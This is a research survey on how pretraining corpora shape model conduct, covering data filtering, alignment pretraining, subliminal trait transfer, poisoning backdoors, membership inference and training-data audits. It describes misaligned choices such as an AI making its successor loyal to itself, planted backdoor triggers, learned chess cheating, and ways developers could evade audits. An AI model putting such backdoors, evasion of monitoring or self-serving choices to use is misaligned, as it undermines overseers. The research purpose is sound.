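Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from others, because a corpus of pages rated 0 is also narrower in other ways. The rise of five points is also small. The gains from the added material are larger and easier to believe, and they suggest that a model can learn what it needs from text about harm, without training on the originals.

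EleutherAI later attacked some of the same models. The filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of compliance also made them comply with harmful requests. EleutherAI's own filtered models had resisted fine-tuning on biology for thousands of steps, and this contrast is the main evidence for its conjecture. But the biology tests measured hazardous knowledge, while the attacks on these models tested willingness to comply. A model that tries to explain a weapon but gets the science wrong would look safe on a test of knowledge and unsafe on a test of willingness. Testing the conjecture properly would require filtering both a body of facts and a kind of conduct from the same corpus, then measuring both outcomes under the same attacks.

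The timing of safety material may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, with ordinary text generation, the most robust models were first trained on safety material after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. Introducing it from the start worked best only when generation used a search procedure that steers away from text the model associates with harm.

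### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

The toxicity studies imply that filtering makes a model harder to teach. But when Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from a corpus, the model trained on it learned to decline medical questions better than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

They suspected that the model was just detecting unfamiliar words, and tested this by fitting simple classifiers to the models' activations. The filtered models separated medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. The filtered models did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. This fits their explanation, but the explanation doesn't extend to abuse, because insults consist mostly of words that also appear in harmless sentences in the training data.

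The result doesn't contradict the toxicity studies, but its practical use is limited. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it answer questions on neurology while refusing those on infectious disease. The result also depends on the filtering method, since a model trained with loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens in the input, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

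### Stories about AI

The web contains a lot of fiction and safety research about machines that deceive or overthrow people. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text and then told it is an AI will predict that it should behave the same way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means conduct that conflicts with the developers' intentions. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, Anthropic attributes some of its models' past misconduct mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself.

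Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web text. For the second, they removed text that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters as hostile, which took out 9.3 per cent of the main corpus. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added machine-written news articles, research papers, stories and other documents, amounting to about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

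The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The first set of scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and the added documents covered situations like these. The second set came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents for it. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

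| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI clearly changed the model's answers, which counts against the view that filtering can't affect propensities. But the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random choice, so the result doesn't show that web text had made it hostile. The filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as alarming text, so the experiment can't show which kind mattered.

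Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. For each article question, the team had generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well, which comes close to teaching the answers. The textbook questions are a fairer test, and the models improved just as much on them. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, and the tested models only had to choose between two given actions. They may have learned what a well-behaved AI does in such scenarios without learning much that would help them behave well during a long task.

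The added documents reduced some abilities. Including accounts of good AI throughout training lowered the model's average on seven capability tests, measured after post-training, from 49 per cent to 45. Its score on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge on which licensed-text models also do badly, fell from 66 to 55. Adding the documents only near the end of training limited the fall in the average to two points.

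### How much survives post-training

Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose training data included accounts of well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model whose training data included extra accounts of bad AI also behaved better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that more exposure to bad conduct made it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity.

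Models trained on a narrow, unsafe task, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly in general. Adding documents with good examples did not prevent this.

Researchers disagree about whether the documents have to be included from the start of training. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding them only in the last 1 per cent of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, and used about a tenth as many documents. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found the opposite for some kinds of conduct. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written list of values, into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. For example, part of a web page might be followed by a few sentences on what a conscientious assistant would think of it. Post-training then taught the model to speak as that assistant.

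Their largest models had three billion parameters. Models trained on the reflections from the beginning chose risky actions less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, while models given the reflections only at the end did no better than models without them. The advantage of starting early grew from about four percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. For resistance to jailbreaks, adding the reflections late was enough, and every version with reflections beat a model that had simply not learned from harmful documents. The two teams' results may differ because a document about what some AI did teaches a model something different from a judgement attached to an ordinary web page. Nobody has tested both kinds of text on the same model.

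The companies' findings also conflict. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the work on self-fulfilling misalignment by adding documents during midtraining, the late stage of pretraining. According to the summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects tended to disappear once the models were trained to reason, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Anthropic, by contrast, found that documents about the values it wants Claude to have, and stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved conduct on tests that looked nothing like them. Baines and colleagues report that these gains could survive reinforcement learning. In separate experiments, Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens explaining a set of principles, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of good conduct.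 For every number of examples tested, these models behaved better than those trained on the examples alone.

Baines and colleagues then looked for conditions in which the effect fails. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, and wrote documents describing clerks who follow a fair-allocation charter and never consider price. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of these documents, then on 8,192 examples of the job. In every example, the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the clerk could have been following the charter or minimising price. When the charter and the lowest price later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

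The team repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples (2 per cent) to favour the cheaper crew over the charter. The model then followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, but in conversation it still recited the charter and said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before. The text had given the model lasting knowledge of the charter but only a weak propensity to follow it.

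Other changes to post-training also weakened the effect. In a smaller model, training on text about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over a control when the team fine-tuned on worked examples, but by only 8 points when the team used reinforcement learning without letting the model reason first. Two of the charter's clauses never came up in the fine-tuning examples. The large model, when fine-tuned only on choices that followed the charter, still obeyed those two clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had never been trained on text about them.

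These experiments used an invented code that appeared nowhere else in the corpus, and most of them were single runs. Honesty may be harder to train away, because ordinary text contains many reasons for it. But real post-training data surely contains more than a few examples that reward the wrong behavior, so a developer can't rely on the choice of pretraining text to outweigh them.

### What licence and date rules do to values

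Nobody designed the licensed corpora to shape a model's conduct, and the main comparisons of them, by Kandpal and colleagues and by Nezhurina and colleagues, tested only knowledge, reasoning and programming. Longpre and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about conduct. They removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile, EleutherAI's older corpus, and measured how toxic output and the ability to recognise toxicity changed.

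| Source removed | Change in toxic output | Change in recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Books | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| Common Crawl web pages | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Academic papers | −1.2% | 0.0% |
| Legal text | +0.8% | −0.4% |
| Wikipedia | +4.2% | −0.4% |

Books were the most profane and sexually explicit source in the corpus, and among the best written. The largest figures rest heavily on one noisy measure of bias, so only their direction deserves much weight. They suggest that KL3M, which consists mostly of company filings and official documents, would expose a model to little abusive text but leave it poor at recognising abuse. Common Corpus, which relies on old books and newspapers, might do the reverse. Both predictions are guesses based on what the corpora contain. A direct test would give models trained on each corpus the same post-training and then compare their conduct.

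A low toxicity score would be poor evidence that an old corpus is free of prejudice. Perspective and the classifiers that cleaned parts of the Common Pile were trained on comments from online forums, so they detect the kind of abuse people write online. An ethnographer writing in 1905 could rank the races in courteous prose that these tools would not flag. Official text has the same problem, since governments wrote segregation and exclusion into law in neutral language.

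Asking about moral questions is more informative for vintage models. Yakura and colleagues' experiment with talkie and the antisemitic output of Kocur's Polish models both point to period prejudice, but neither provides a rate to compare with a modern model's. A method used by Minder and colleagues might provide a comparable measure. They gave models dilemmas in which each option favours a particular value, such as truthfulness or care, and combined the choices into a ranking of 16 values. Models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. Giving the same dilemmas to talkie and its modern twin, after identical post-training, would show how much the old text had changed talkie's priorities.

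A more recent cutoff seems to matter much less. Longpre and colleagues compared web text collected between 2013 and 2022 and found the later collections slightly less toxic.

Date and licence rules also change what a model reads about AI. An early cutoff removes nearly all writing about AI, and if Tice and colleagues' filtering result also holds for date cutoffs, this might make a model slightly less likely to choose misaligned actions. But old books contain many servants who deceive their masters and officials who cling to power, and a model could draw on them. A licence rule probably has a mixed effect, because it excludes most science fiction since 1930 but admits openly licensed research on how AI systems might scheme.

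### Whether a model has to understand bad conduct to avoid it

The case for leaving bad text in is that a model has to recognise a harmful request to decline it. A request to help with fraud may be polite, and only someone who knows how the fraud works will recognise it. Li and colleagues make a similar point about people, who often give offence because they don't realise how their words could be offensive. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects that a model that has never seen an AI behave badly will work out reasons to do so once it is clever enough. If so, removing such examples only postpones the problem and leaves the model without practice in rejecting those reasons.

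The best reply is that a model can gain this understanding without reading the original material. Maini and colleagues got their best results by adding rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues improved their models with documents, many of which describe an AI that considers the bad option and then rejects it. A developer could therefore replace the raw text with explanations. Removing text about AI may not be worth the trouble, because when Tice and colleagues combined removal with accounts of good conduct, the model did about as well as with the accounts alone.

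None of this addresses the commenter's argument about smarter models. The scenarios gave the models both options, so they can't show whether the models would have thought of the bad one on their own. The models were also too weak to carry out a sophisticated deception.

Some text about misconduct is closer to hazardous knowledge. For example, Tice and colleagues point to detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. This information is precise and comes from a limited set of documents, so EleutherAI's conjecture suggests that filtering should work on it, at least until the model can search the web.

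## What the absence of a text from the corpus guarantees

A model can't depend on a text if neither the text nor anything derived from it played any part in training. But the model may still know what the text says, or even produce its exact words, because other sources can supply both.

### The exact guarantee

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, a paper on copyright, offers a useful way to define "derived". Imagine a diagram with an arrow from each work to every later work that stems from it, such as a translation or a parody. To scrub a work from a corpus, a developer deletes the work and everything its arrows lead to. If only the remaining text affects training, then for any two versions of the work, c and c′,

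P(θ | the work said c) = P(θ | the work said c′)

where θ stands for the trained parameters. Exact unlearning aims at the same standard. Suppose an unpublished letter records that a household owned 19 silver spoons, and nobody has ever quoted it. A model trained without the letter might guess 19 when asked, but it would have guessed 19 just as often if the letter had said 12.

The equation has to hold for everything that shapes the model, including filters, example answers and other models that score its attempts. It doesn't apply to text that a user pastes into the prompt or that a search tool retrieves.

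Unlike the spoons, most facts appear in several independent accounts, and a model can learn them from any that remain in the corpus. The guarantee is therefore better suited to copyright than to safety, because copyright protects only an author's expression of an idea, while a hazard usually lies in the idea itself.

Nobody has Cohen's diagram for a real corpus, either. The Common Pile paper acknowledges that some laundered works and quoted passages probably remain in the dataset, and these correspond to arrows in the diagram that the dataset's builders couldn't see.

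### Near access-freeness

A developer who does train on copyrighted works may want to limit how much this increases the chance of copying them. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a formal limit called near access-freeness. They compare the model p with a "safe" model trained without access to a given work C. In its strictest form, the definition calls p k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every output y that p can produce,

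log₂ ( p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x) ) ≤ k

Let V_C be the set of outputs similar enough to C to count as copies. Adding up the probabilities of those outputs gives

p(V_C | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(V_C | x)

Suppose the safe model has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of reproducing a page of a certain novel by accident, and k is 10. The real model's chance is then at most 1 in 2⁹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. Training on the novel may have made copying 1,024 times more likely, but the chance is still negligible.

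Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. The developer splits the corpus in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives every possible output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example below, each model has memorised one poem and recites it half the time.

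| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poem B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined model never recites either poem. Its other outputs are at most twice as likely as under either original model, so k is 1.

Vyas and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on licensed text, or only on text older than the work in question, could serve as the safe model. Such a model has a k of 0 when compared with itself, but this doesn't limit how likely it is to copy the work. To be useful as a safe model, it must also be very unlikely to copy, which requires a corpus with no hidden copies and a prompt that doesn't give the text away. Any capable model will repeat a passage if the user supplies it and asks for it back. Vyas and colleagues accept this, and liken it to pasting text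 into a word processor.

Cohen proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still copy its training data word for word. Suppose a prompt describes the ideas in a children's book without using any of its wording. Model 1 has memorised the book and always outputs it in response, while Model 2 outputs it with probability 10⁻³⁰. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, which is 10⁻³⁰ for the book and 0 for everything else, and rescales them, so it outputs the book every time. The inequality still holds, but only because k for this prompt is about 100, which is too large for the limit to be useful.

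Keeping k small for every prompt isn't enough, because each answer can still reveal up to k bits of the training data. Cohen constructs a model that meets the definition for any k above zero, but a user can still recover the whole corpus from it by asking enough questions. These cases are deliberately awkward, and Cohen acknowledges that the method may work well in many ordinary ones.

Another objection, which Cohen takes from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, is legal. A court asks whether the defendant copied the work, and it is no defence that a different model might have produced the same words.

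Cohen's alternative definition covers everything a user does with a model. If a user would almost never copy the work using a model trained without it, the definition requires that they also almost never copy it using the real model. When nothing in the corpus stems from the work, the two models are the same and the condition holds automatically. This supports licensed corpora better than near access-freeness does, but it too depends on having identified every text in the corpus that stems from the work.

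### Completing passages that were removed

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer removes passages but misses some of the related text. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

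The team deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages, which removed 0.05 per cent of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. When the team also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 per cent, but this removed 31 per cent of the corpus.

Near-copies explain most of the surviving passages. One came from a genealogy site that repeats its question about the origins of "the Irish McSweeney family" for thousands of other surnames. A model that has seen the template needs only the name, which is in the prompt. Another was a standard definition of dyslexia that many pages repeat with small changes. Liu and colleagues found close variants in the original corpus for every surviving passage they looked up. Under the five-token rule, most surviving passages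 were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

These results are consistent with the exact guarantee, because text related to the passages was still in the corpus. The 40 per cent reproduction rate does not necessarily apply to other omitted text, because the team tested only passages that the first model had already memorised, and models tend to memorise text that appears many times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the removal on another model with 1,000 passages, observes that much of the memorised text was software licences and other boilerplate. Such text has far more near-copies than a little-known novel does.

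The result is more worrying for a famous novel, because reviews, study guides and fan sites quote fragments of it, and some of those pages carry open licences. The Common Pile's duplicate check wouldn't catch these quotations, because it compares documents in the corpus only with one another, and the corpus's builders don't have a copy of the novel to check against. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues deliberately trained models on altered fragments of a text until the models could reproduce all of it. Larger models generally did this more easily, so scattered quotations may matter more as models grow.

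### Working out what is missing

Critics of filtering argue that a sufficiently capable model will work out the missing knowledge for itself. Their argument needs three premises:

1. The missing knowledge follows from material that the developer left in.
2. The model reasons well enough to get from one to the other.
3. The model or its user can tell a correct result from a plausible mistake.

If all three hold, filtering only delays a capable model. To prevent one, the developer would have to remove so much general science or reasoning ability that the model would be of little use to anyone. The critics add that a user doesn't have to name the forbidden subject, but can describe the result they want and let the model find a way to achieve it.

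Practical know-how doesn't follow from theory. General chemistry is consistent with many possible temperatures, concentrations and orders of steps, and usually only an experiment shows which of them work. A model can't derive some facts at all, such as what a particular laboratory measured on a particular day, because they could easily have been different.

If laboratory skill was never written down, an unfiltered model won't have learned it either, so filtering offers no extra protection there. Filtering helps most with published knowledge that a clever reader couldn't easily derive, such as the results of long trial and error. The share of dangerous knowledge that fits this description will vary by field, and nobody seems to have measured it.

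In 2026 the strongest language models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the premise about reasoning ability is now hard to deny, at least in mathematics. When EleutherAI released its filtered models in 2025, its defenders could also dispute that premise by saying that language models were poor at original work.

However, mathematics is the critics' strongest case, because a theorem follows entirely from its axioms and a program can check each step of a proof. Software comes close, since a model can run an attack on a test system and see whether it works. That may be another reason removing security text from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training reduced its hacking skill so little. In biology, checking a result can take weeks in a laboratory. A model may propose ten reasonable procedures, but these are not much help to a user without the training to choose between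 them. They would help an expert more, although experts also need the model less.

The existing experiments can't settle whether a strong model could work out what was removed from its corpus, because EleutherAI's filtered models and talkie are both far weaker than current models, and EleutherAI's questions mostly tested recall. A better test would remove a harmless, well-understood branch of chemistry from the corpus of a strong reasoning model, then ask it some questions about that branch whose answers follow from theory and others whose answers depend on measurements. If the model answered only the first kind, filtering would still protect know-how. No one appears to have published such a test, which would require training a leading model from scratch.

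### What a model inherits from other models

A text can also influence a model without being in its corpus, through another model that was trained on it. Developers use unrestricted models to write training text, repair scans, label documents and judge answers. In Cohen's diagram, each of these uses adds an arrow from all of the unrestricted model's training data.

How much one model can pass to another through training depends on its role. A model that writes training text can pass on whole facts and phrases. A judge that only picks the better of two answers conveys at most one bit per comparison, so 100,000 comparisons convey at most 12.5 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 2,000-word article. That is far too little to pass on a library, but plenty to change a model's style or opinions. Talkie's list-like answers after training with Claude as judge are consistent with this.

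Even if developers read what a helper model writes and delete anything unsuitable, a model trained on what remains may still pick up the helper's traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

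Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models built on the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. They also gave a mathematical reason to expect this. If two models start from the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's outputs, whatever they are about, tends to move its parameters in the same direction as the other's. A developer who trains a base model from scratch on licensed text, then fine-tunes it on answers from another company's model, would therefore seem to be safe from this kind of transfer.

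Later work has weakened the condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with small teacher and student models that differed in starting parameters, training data order, corpus, size or architecture. Some transfer occurred in every case, but it was usually much weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. With the same model, 97 per cent of students named the animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and data order, 19 per cent did so, with a typical gain of less than one point.

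*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same numbers named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the signal depends partly on details of the teacher's internal representation that other models don't share.

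*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reviews other studies suggesting that traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Transfer through prose matters more in practice because developers train on synthetic articles and conversations, not lists of numbers.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the size of the adapter used for fine-tuning and vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained to prefer wolves named them in up to 50 per cent of answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, and in about 13 per cent with no instructions, compared with 9 per cent before training. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the parameters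 of a 160-million-parameter model. The effect therefore doesn't require adapters, though it may still be too fragile to matter much in an ordinary training run.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits more complex than a harmless liking for cats can pass this way, always with a teacher and student from the same base model. A student trained on numbers from a teacher inclined to cheat at computer chess tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, up from 11 per cent before the training. Another student learned part of a hidden rule, answering in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. It did so 23.5 per cent of the time for women's names used in the teacher's training, and never for men's names.

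New knowledge was much harder to pass on. The team trained a teacher model to predict the output of an arbitrary mathematical function, then trained a student model on the teacher's writing about other things. A student trained only on this text learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function. It learned part of the function only when the team also gave it the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which developers often don't have for another company's model. An ability the student already had weakly was easier to pass on. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 per cent to as much as 60 per cent after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests.

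These results are fairly reassuring for a developer who has filtered out a hazardous subject, since missing facts are unlikely to return through text about something else. They are less reassuring for a developer who chose a corpus to avoid certain propensities, because training on a teacher model's example answers could bring those propensities back, even if the developer checked every answer. All of these experiments used fine-tuning, so it is still unclear what happens when a model trains on large amounts of synthetic text from the start.

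### Planted text and who can write to the corpus

Developers also can't rely on billions of good documents to dilute the effect of a few bad ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora containing 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 weren't enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 planted documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its tokens.

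The effect depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. Enlarging the corpus or keeping most of it clean therefore gives little protection. But producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and to notice. The team didn't show that 250 documents in pretraining could produce something subtler, or that the effect would survive all of a developer's post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

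If a few hundred documents can be enough, the risk depends on whether an outsider can get that many into any one source. Licensed and public-domain sources differ greatly in how easy that is.

| Source | Who can add text | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Wikis | Almost anyone | Other editors may notice |
| Question-and-answer forums | Anyone with an account | Votes and moderators |
| Public code and comments on it | Anyone with an account | Quality filters |
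| Openly licensed web pages | The site's owner, and sometimes its readers | The developer's choice of sites |
| Patents | Anyone who applies | Fees and a named applicant |
| Journal articles | Authors whose papers are accepted | Editors and reviewers |
| Company filings | Registered companies and their agents | Legal liability |
| Government reports | Officials | Internal approval |
| Books printed before 1929 | Nobody | A forged or misdated scan |

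Open licences are especially common on sites that anyone can edit, because these sites need each contributor's permission in advance for others to revise their text. The Common Pile takes much of its training mixture from such sites, and its manual checks covered the validity of licences, not planted text. Training on the best sources several times also repeats anything planted in them.

This means that a licence rule offers little protection unless the developer also restricts who could have written the text, but it doesn't make the Common Pile riskier than an ordinary web corpus, since anyone can publish a web page. KL3M comes closest to restricting authorship, though by accident, because its ban on share-alike licences also keeps out the wikis and forums.

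## How outsiders can check what a model was trained on

The protection a restricted corpus offers depends on the developer describing it truthfully. Outsiders usually have only the finished model, which contains no list of its training documents, so the description is hard to check. The claim "trained only on licensed text" rules out every unlicensed document, and a tester has to guess which ones the developer might have used and look for signs of them. Even a strong sign can mislead, because models sometimes complete a passage word for word after training only on near-copies of it.

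It is easier to refute a claim that a model was trained only on text from before a certain date than a claim that it was trained only on licensed text. If a model supposedly trained on text up to 1930 can describe the United Nations, its training data must include later text. But a model that can state a fact from an unlicensed book may have learned it elsewhere, because nearly every such fact also appears somewhere in licensed text.

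### Guessing from a model's outputs

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version looks for an unusually low prediction error, since models tend to predict text they have trained on a little better than other text. But some texts are easy to predict even for models that never trained on them, so stronger versions train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the model being tested resembles.

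In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested existing methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. In most settings, the methods barely beat random guessing. The researchers attribute this to the corpus's large size, the small number of passes through it during training, and the fuzzy boundary between texts inside and outside a corpus.

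In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test whether a stronger method would do better. They measured the attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The attack never reached 0.7 on models that had made one pass through a typical amount of text for their size, and it scored 0.553 on the largest, which had about a billion parameters.

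The attack was also often wrong about the texts it ranked highest. Of the top 1,000 for a model with 140 million parameters, 287 were not in the training data. Half of the candidate texts in that experiment came from the training data, which favours the attack. If only one in 100 did, the same cutoff score would produce 28,413 false matches (287 × 99) for every 713 true ones, and about 98 per cent of the matches would be wrong.

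Repeated training text is easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model on the same text ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Developers who train models on licensed text repeat their best sources many times, so membership inference should be better at confirming that they used the text they declared than at detecting an undeclared book they used once.

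*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when the tester combines results from many documents. A newspaper with a large archive therefore has a better chance of detecting its text in a model's training data than the author of a single article.

Even if a membership inference test suggested that a model was trained on a newspaper's articles, the newspaper would struggle to persuade a court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, point out that an accuser has to show that the test rarely gives false positives. That depends on how the model would have behaved without the text, and nobody outside the company can retrain it to find out. Some researchers use articles published after the model's cutoff for comparison, but these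 mention later events, so the test may only be detecting the difference in dates. Unpublished drafts of a book are a closer match, but other people quote and discuss the published version. A model could learn from those pages and assign the published text a higher probability without having been trained on the book itself.

Rights holders can avoid this problem by planting something random in advance. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later it asks how predictable the model finds that number compared with the other possible numbers. If the model never trained on the number, the chance that it ranks among the k most predictable is at most

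k / 1,000,000,000

so a place in the top 1,000 would happen by luck at most once in a million times. Zhang and colleagues also accept hidden watermarks and long word-for-word extracts as sound evidence.

This evidence can show that a text was in the training data, but not that it was absent. Hayes and colleagues found that the attack did no better than chance on many texts that were in the training data, so a negative result is only weak evidence of absence. Failing to get a model to reproduce a text is weak evidence too. Among the 713 correct matches, even the easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

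### Opening the corpus or letting an auditor in

The Common Pile team published its corpus, the code that built it, the training mixture and checkpoints (saved copies of the model's parameters). Anyone can search the corpus for a novel, a virology paper or a test question, and can challenge a licence that looks wrong. Most other developers can't publish their corpora this way because they have no right to redistribute the text.

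Publishing a corpus doesn't prove that the model trained on it and nothing else. An outsider could pay to repeat the whole training run, but small differences in hardware behaviour would still leave the new model with slightly different parameters from the original.

A developer that can't publish its records could show them to an auditor in confidence. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would supply training text and check that developers had used no other text. The paper notes that a developer could cheat by training first on privately scraped text and then on the trust's. Contracts and crawling logs wouldn't expose this if the developer left the scraped text out of them, so the auditor needs some way to check that training on the recorded text produced the model's parameters. According to the paper, companies would probably be reluctant to hand over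 what this check requires.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a procedure for verifying that a model was trained on a particular corpus. It relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Changing any part of the file produces a completely different hash.

1. The developer computes a hash of every document and combines them all, with a random number, into one "seed".
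2. A public formula turns the seed into the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing a single character anywhere in the corpus would give a different order, so the developer can't later find a more innocent corpus that fits the same run.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. The verifier receives the corpus, code, settings and checkpoints, recomputes the seed and confirms the starting point and the order.
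5. The verifier samples documents from each segment of training and checks that the model became better at predicting them just after the segment that supposedly contained them.
6. The verifier measures how far the parameters moved between checkpoints, then retrains suspicious segments to see whether the result roughly matches.

The fifth step uses a simple measure of memorisation,

M(d, W) = average error on held-out documents − error on document d

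where W is a checkpoint. In an honest run, M is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then fades. Sampling 1 per cent of the documents brought the cost of the new tests to 1.3 per cent of the original training computation, before any retraining.

The team tried to cheat its own procedure, using a model of 124 million parameters and 18 training segments.

| Deception | What gave it away |
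|---|---|
| Joining checkpoints from two different runs | A jump in the parameters, and no memorisation of text from before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints by blending two real ones | No memorisation of the text that supposedly produced them |
| Skipping some of the declared text | Too many declared documents with no rise in memorisation |
| Adding undeclared text to one segment | An unusually large change in the parameters, and a mismatch after retraining |

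Undeclared text is the deception that matters most for a provenance claim, and the hardest to catch. The memorisation test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to sample. Retraining can detect it, but only in the segments the verifier chooses. If the developer had added text to half of the 18 segments, retraining three at random would catch it about 90 per cent of the time. If only one segment had added text, the chance would fall to one in six, and the verifier would have to rely on seeing a jump in the parameters. A developer might be able to hide that jump by secretly using smaller training steps.

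Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The smallest addition they tried was 5 per cent of one segment, or about 25 million tokens. Yet Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens to catch up on medicine. A secret addition of that size would be 1/250 of the smallest one Choi's team tested. The procedure could therefore give good evidence that a model trained mostly on the declared corpus, but much weaker evidence that it trained on nothing else.

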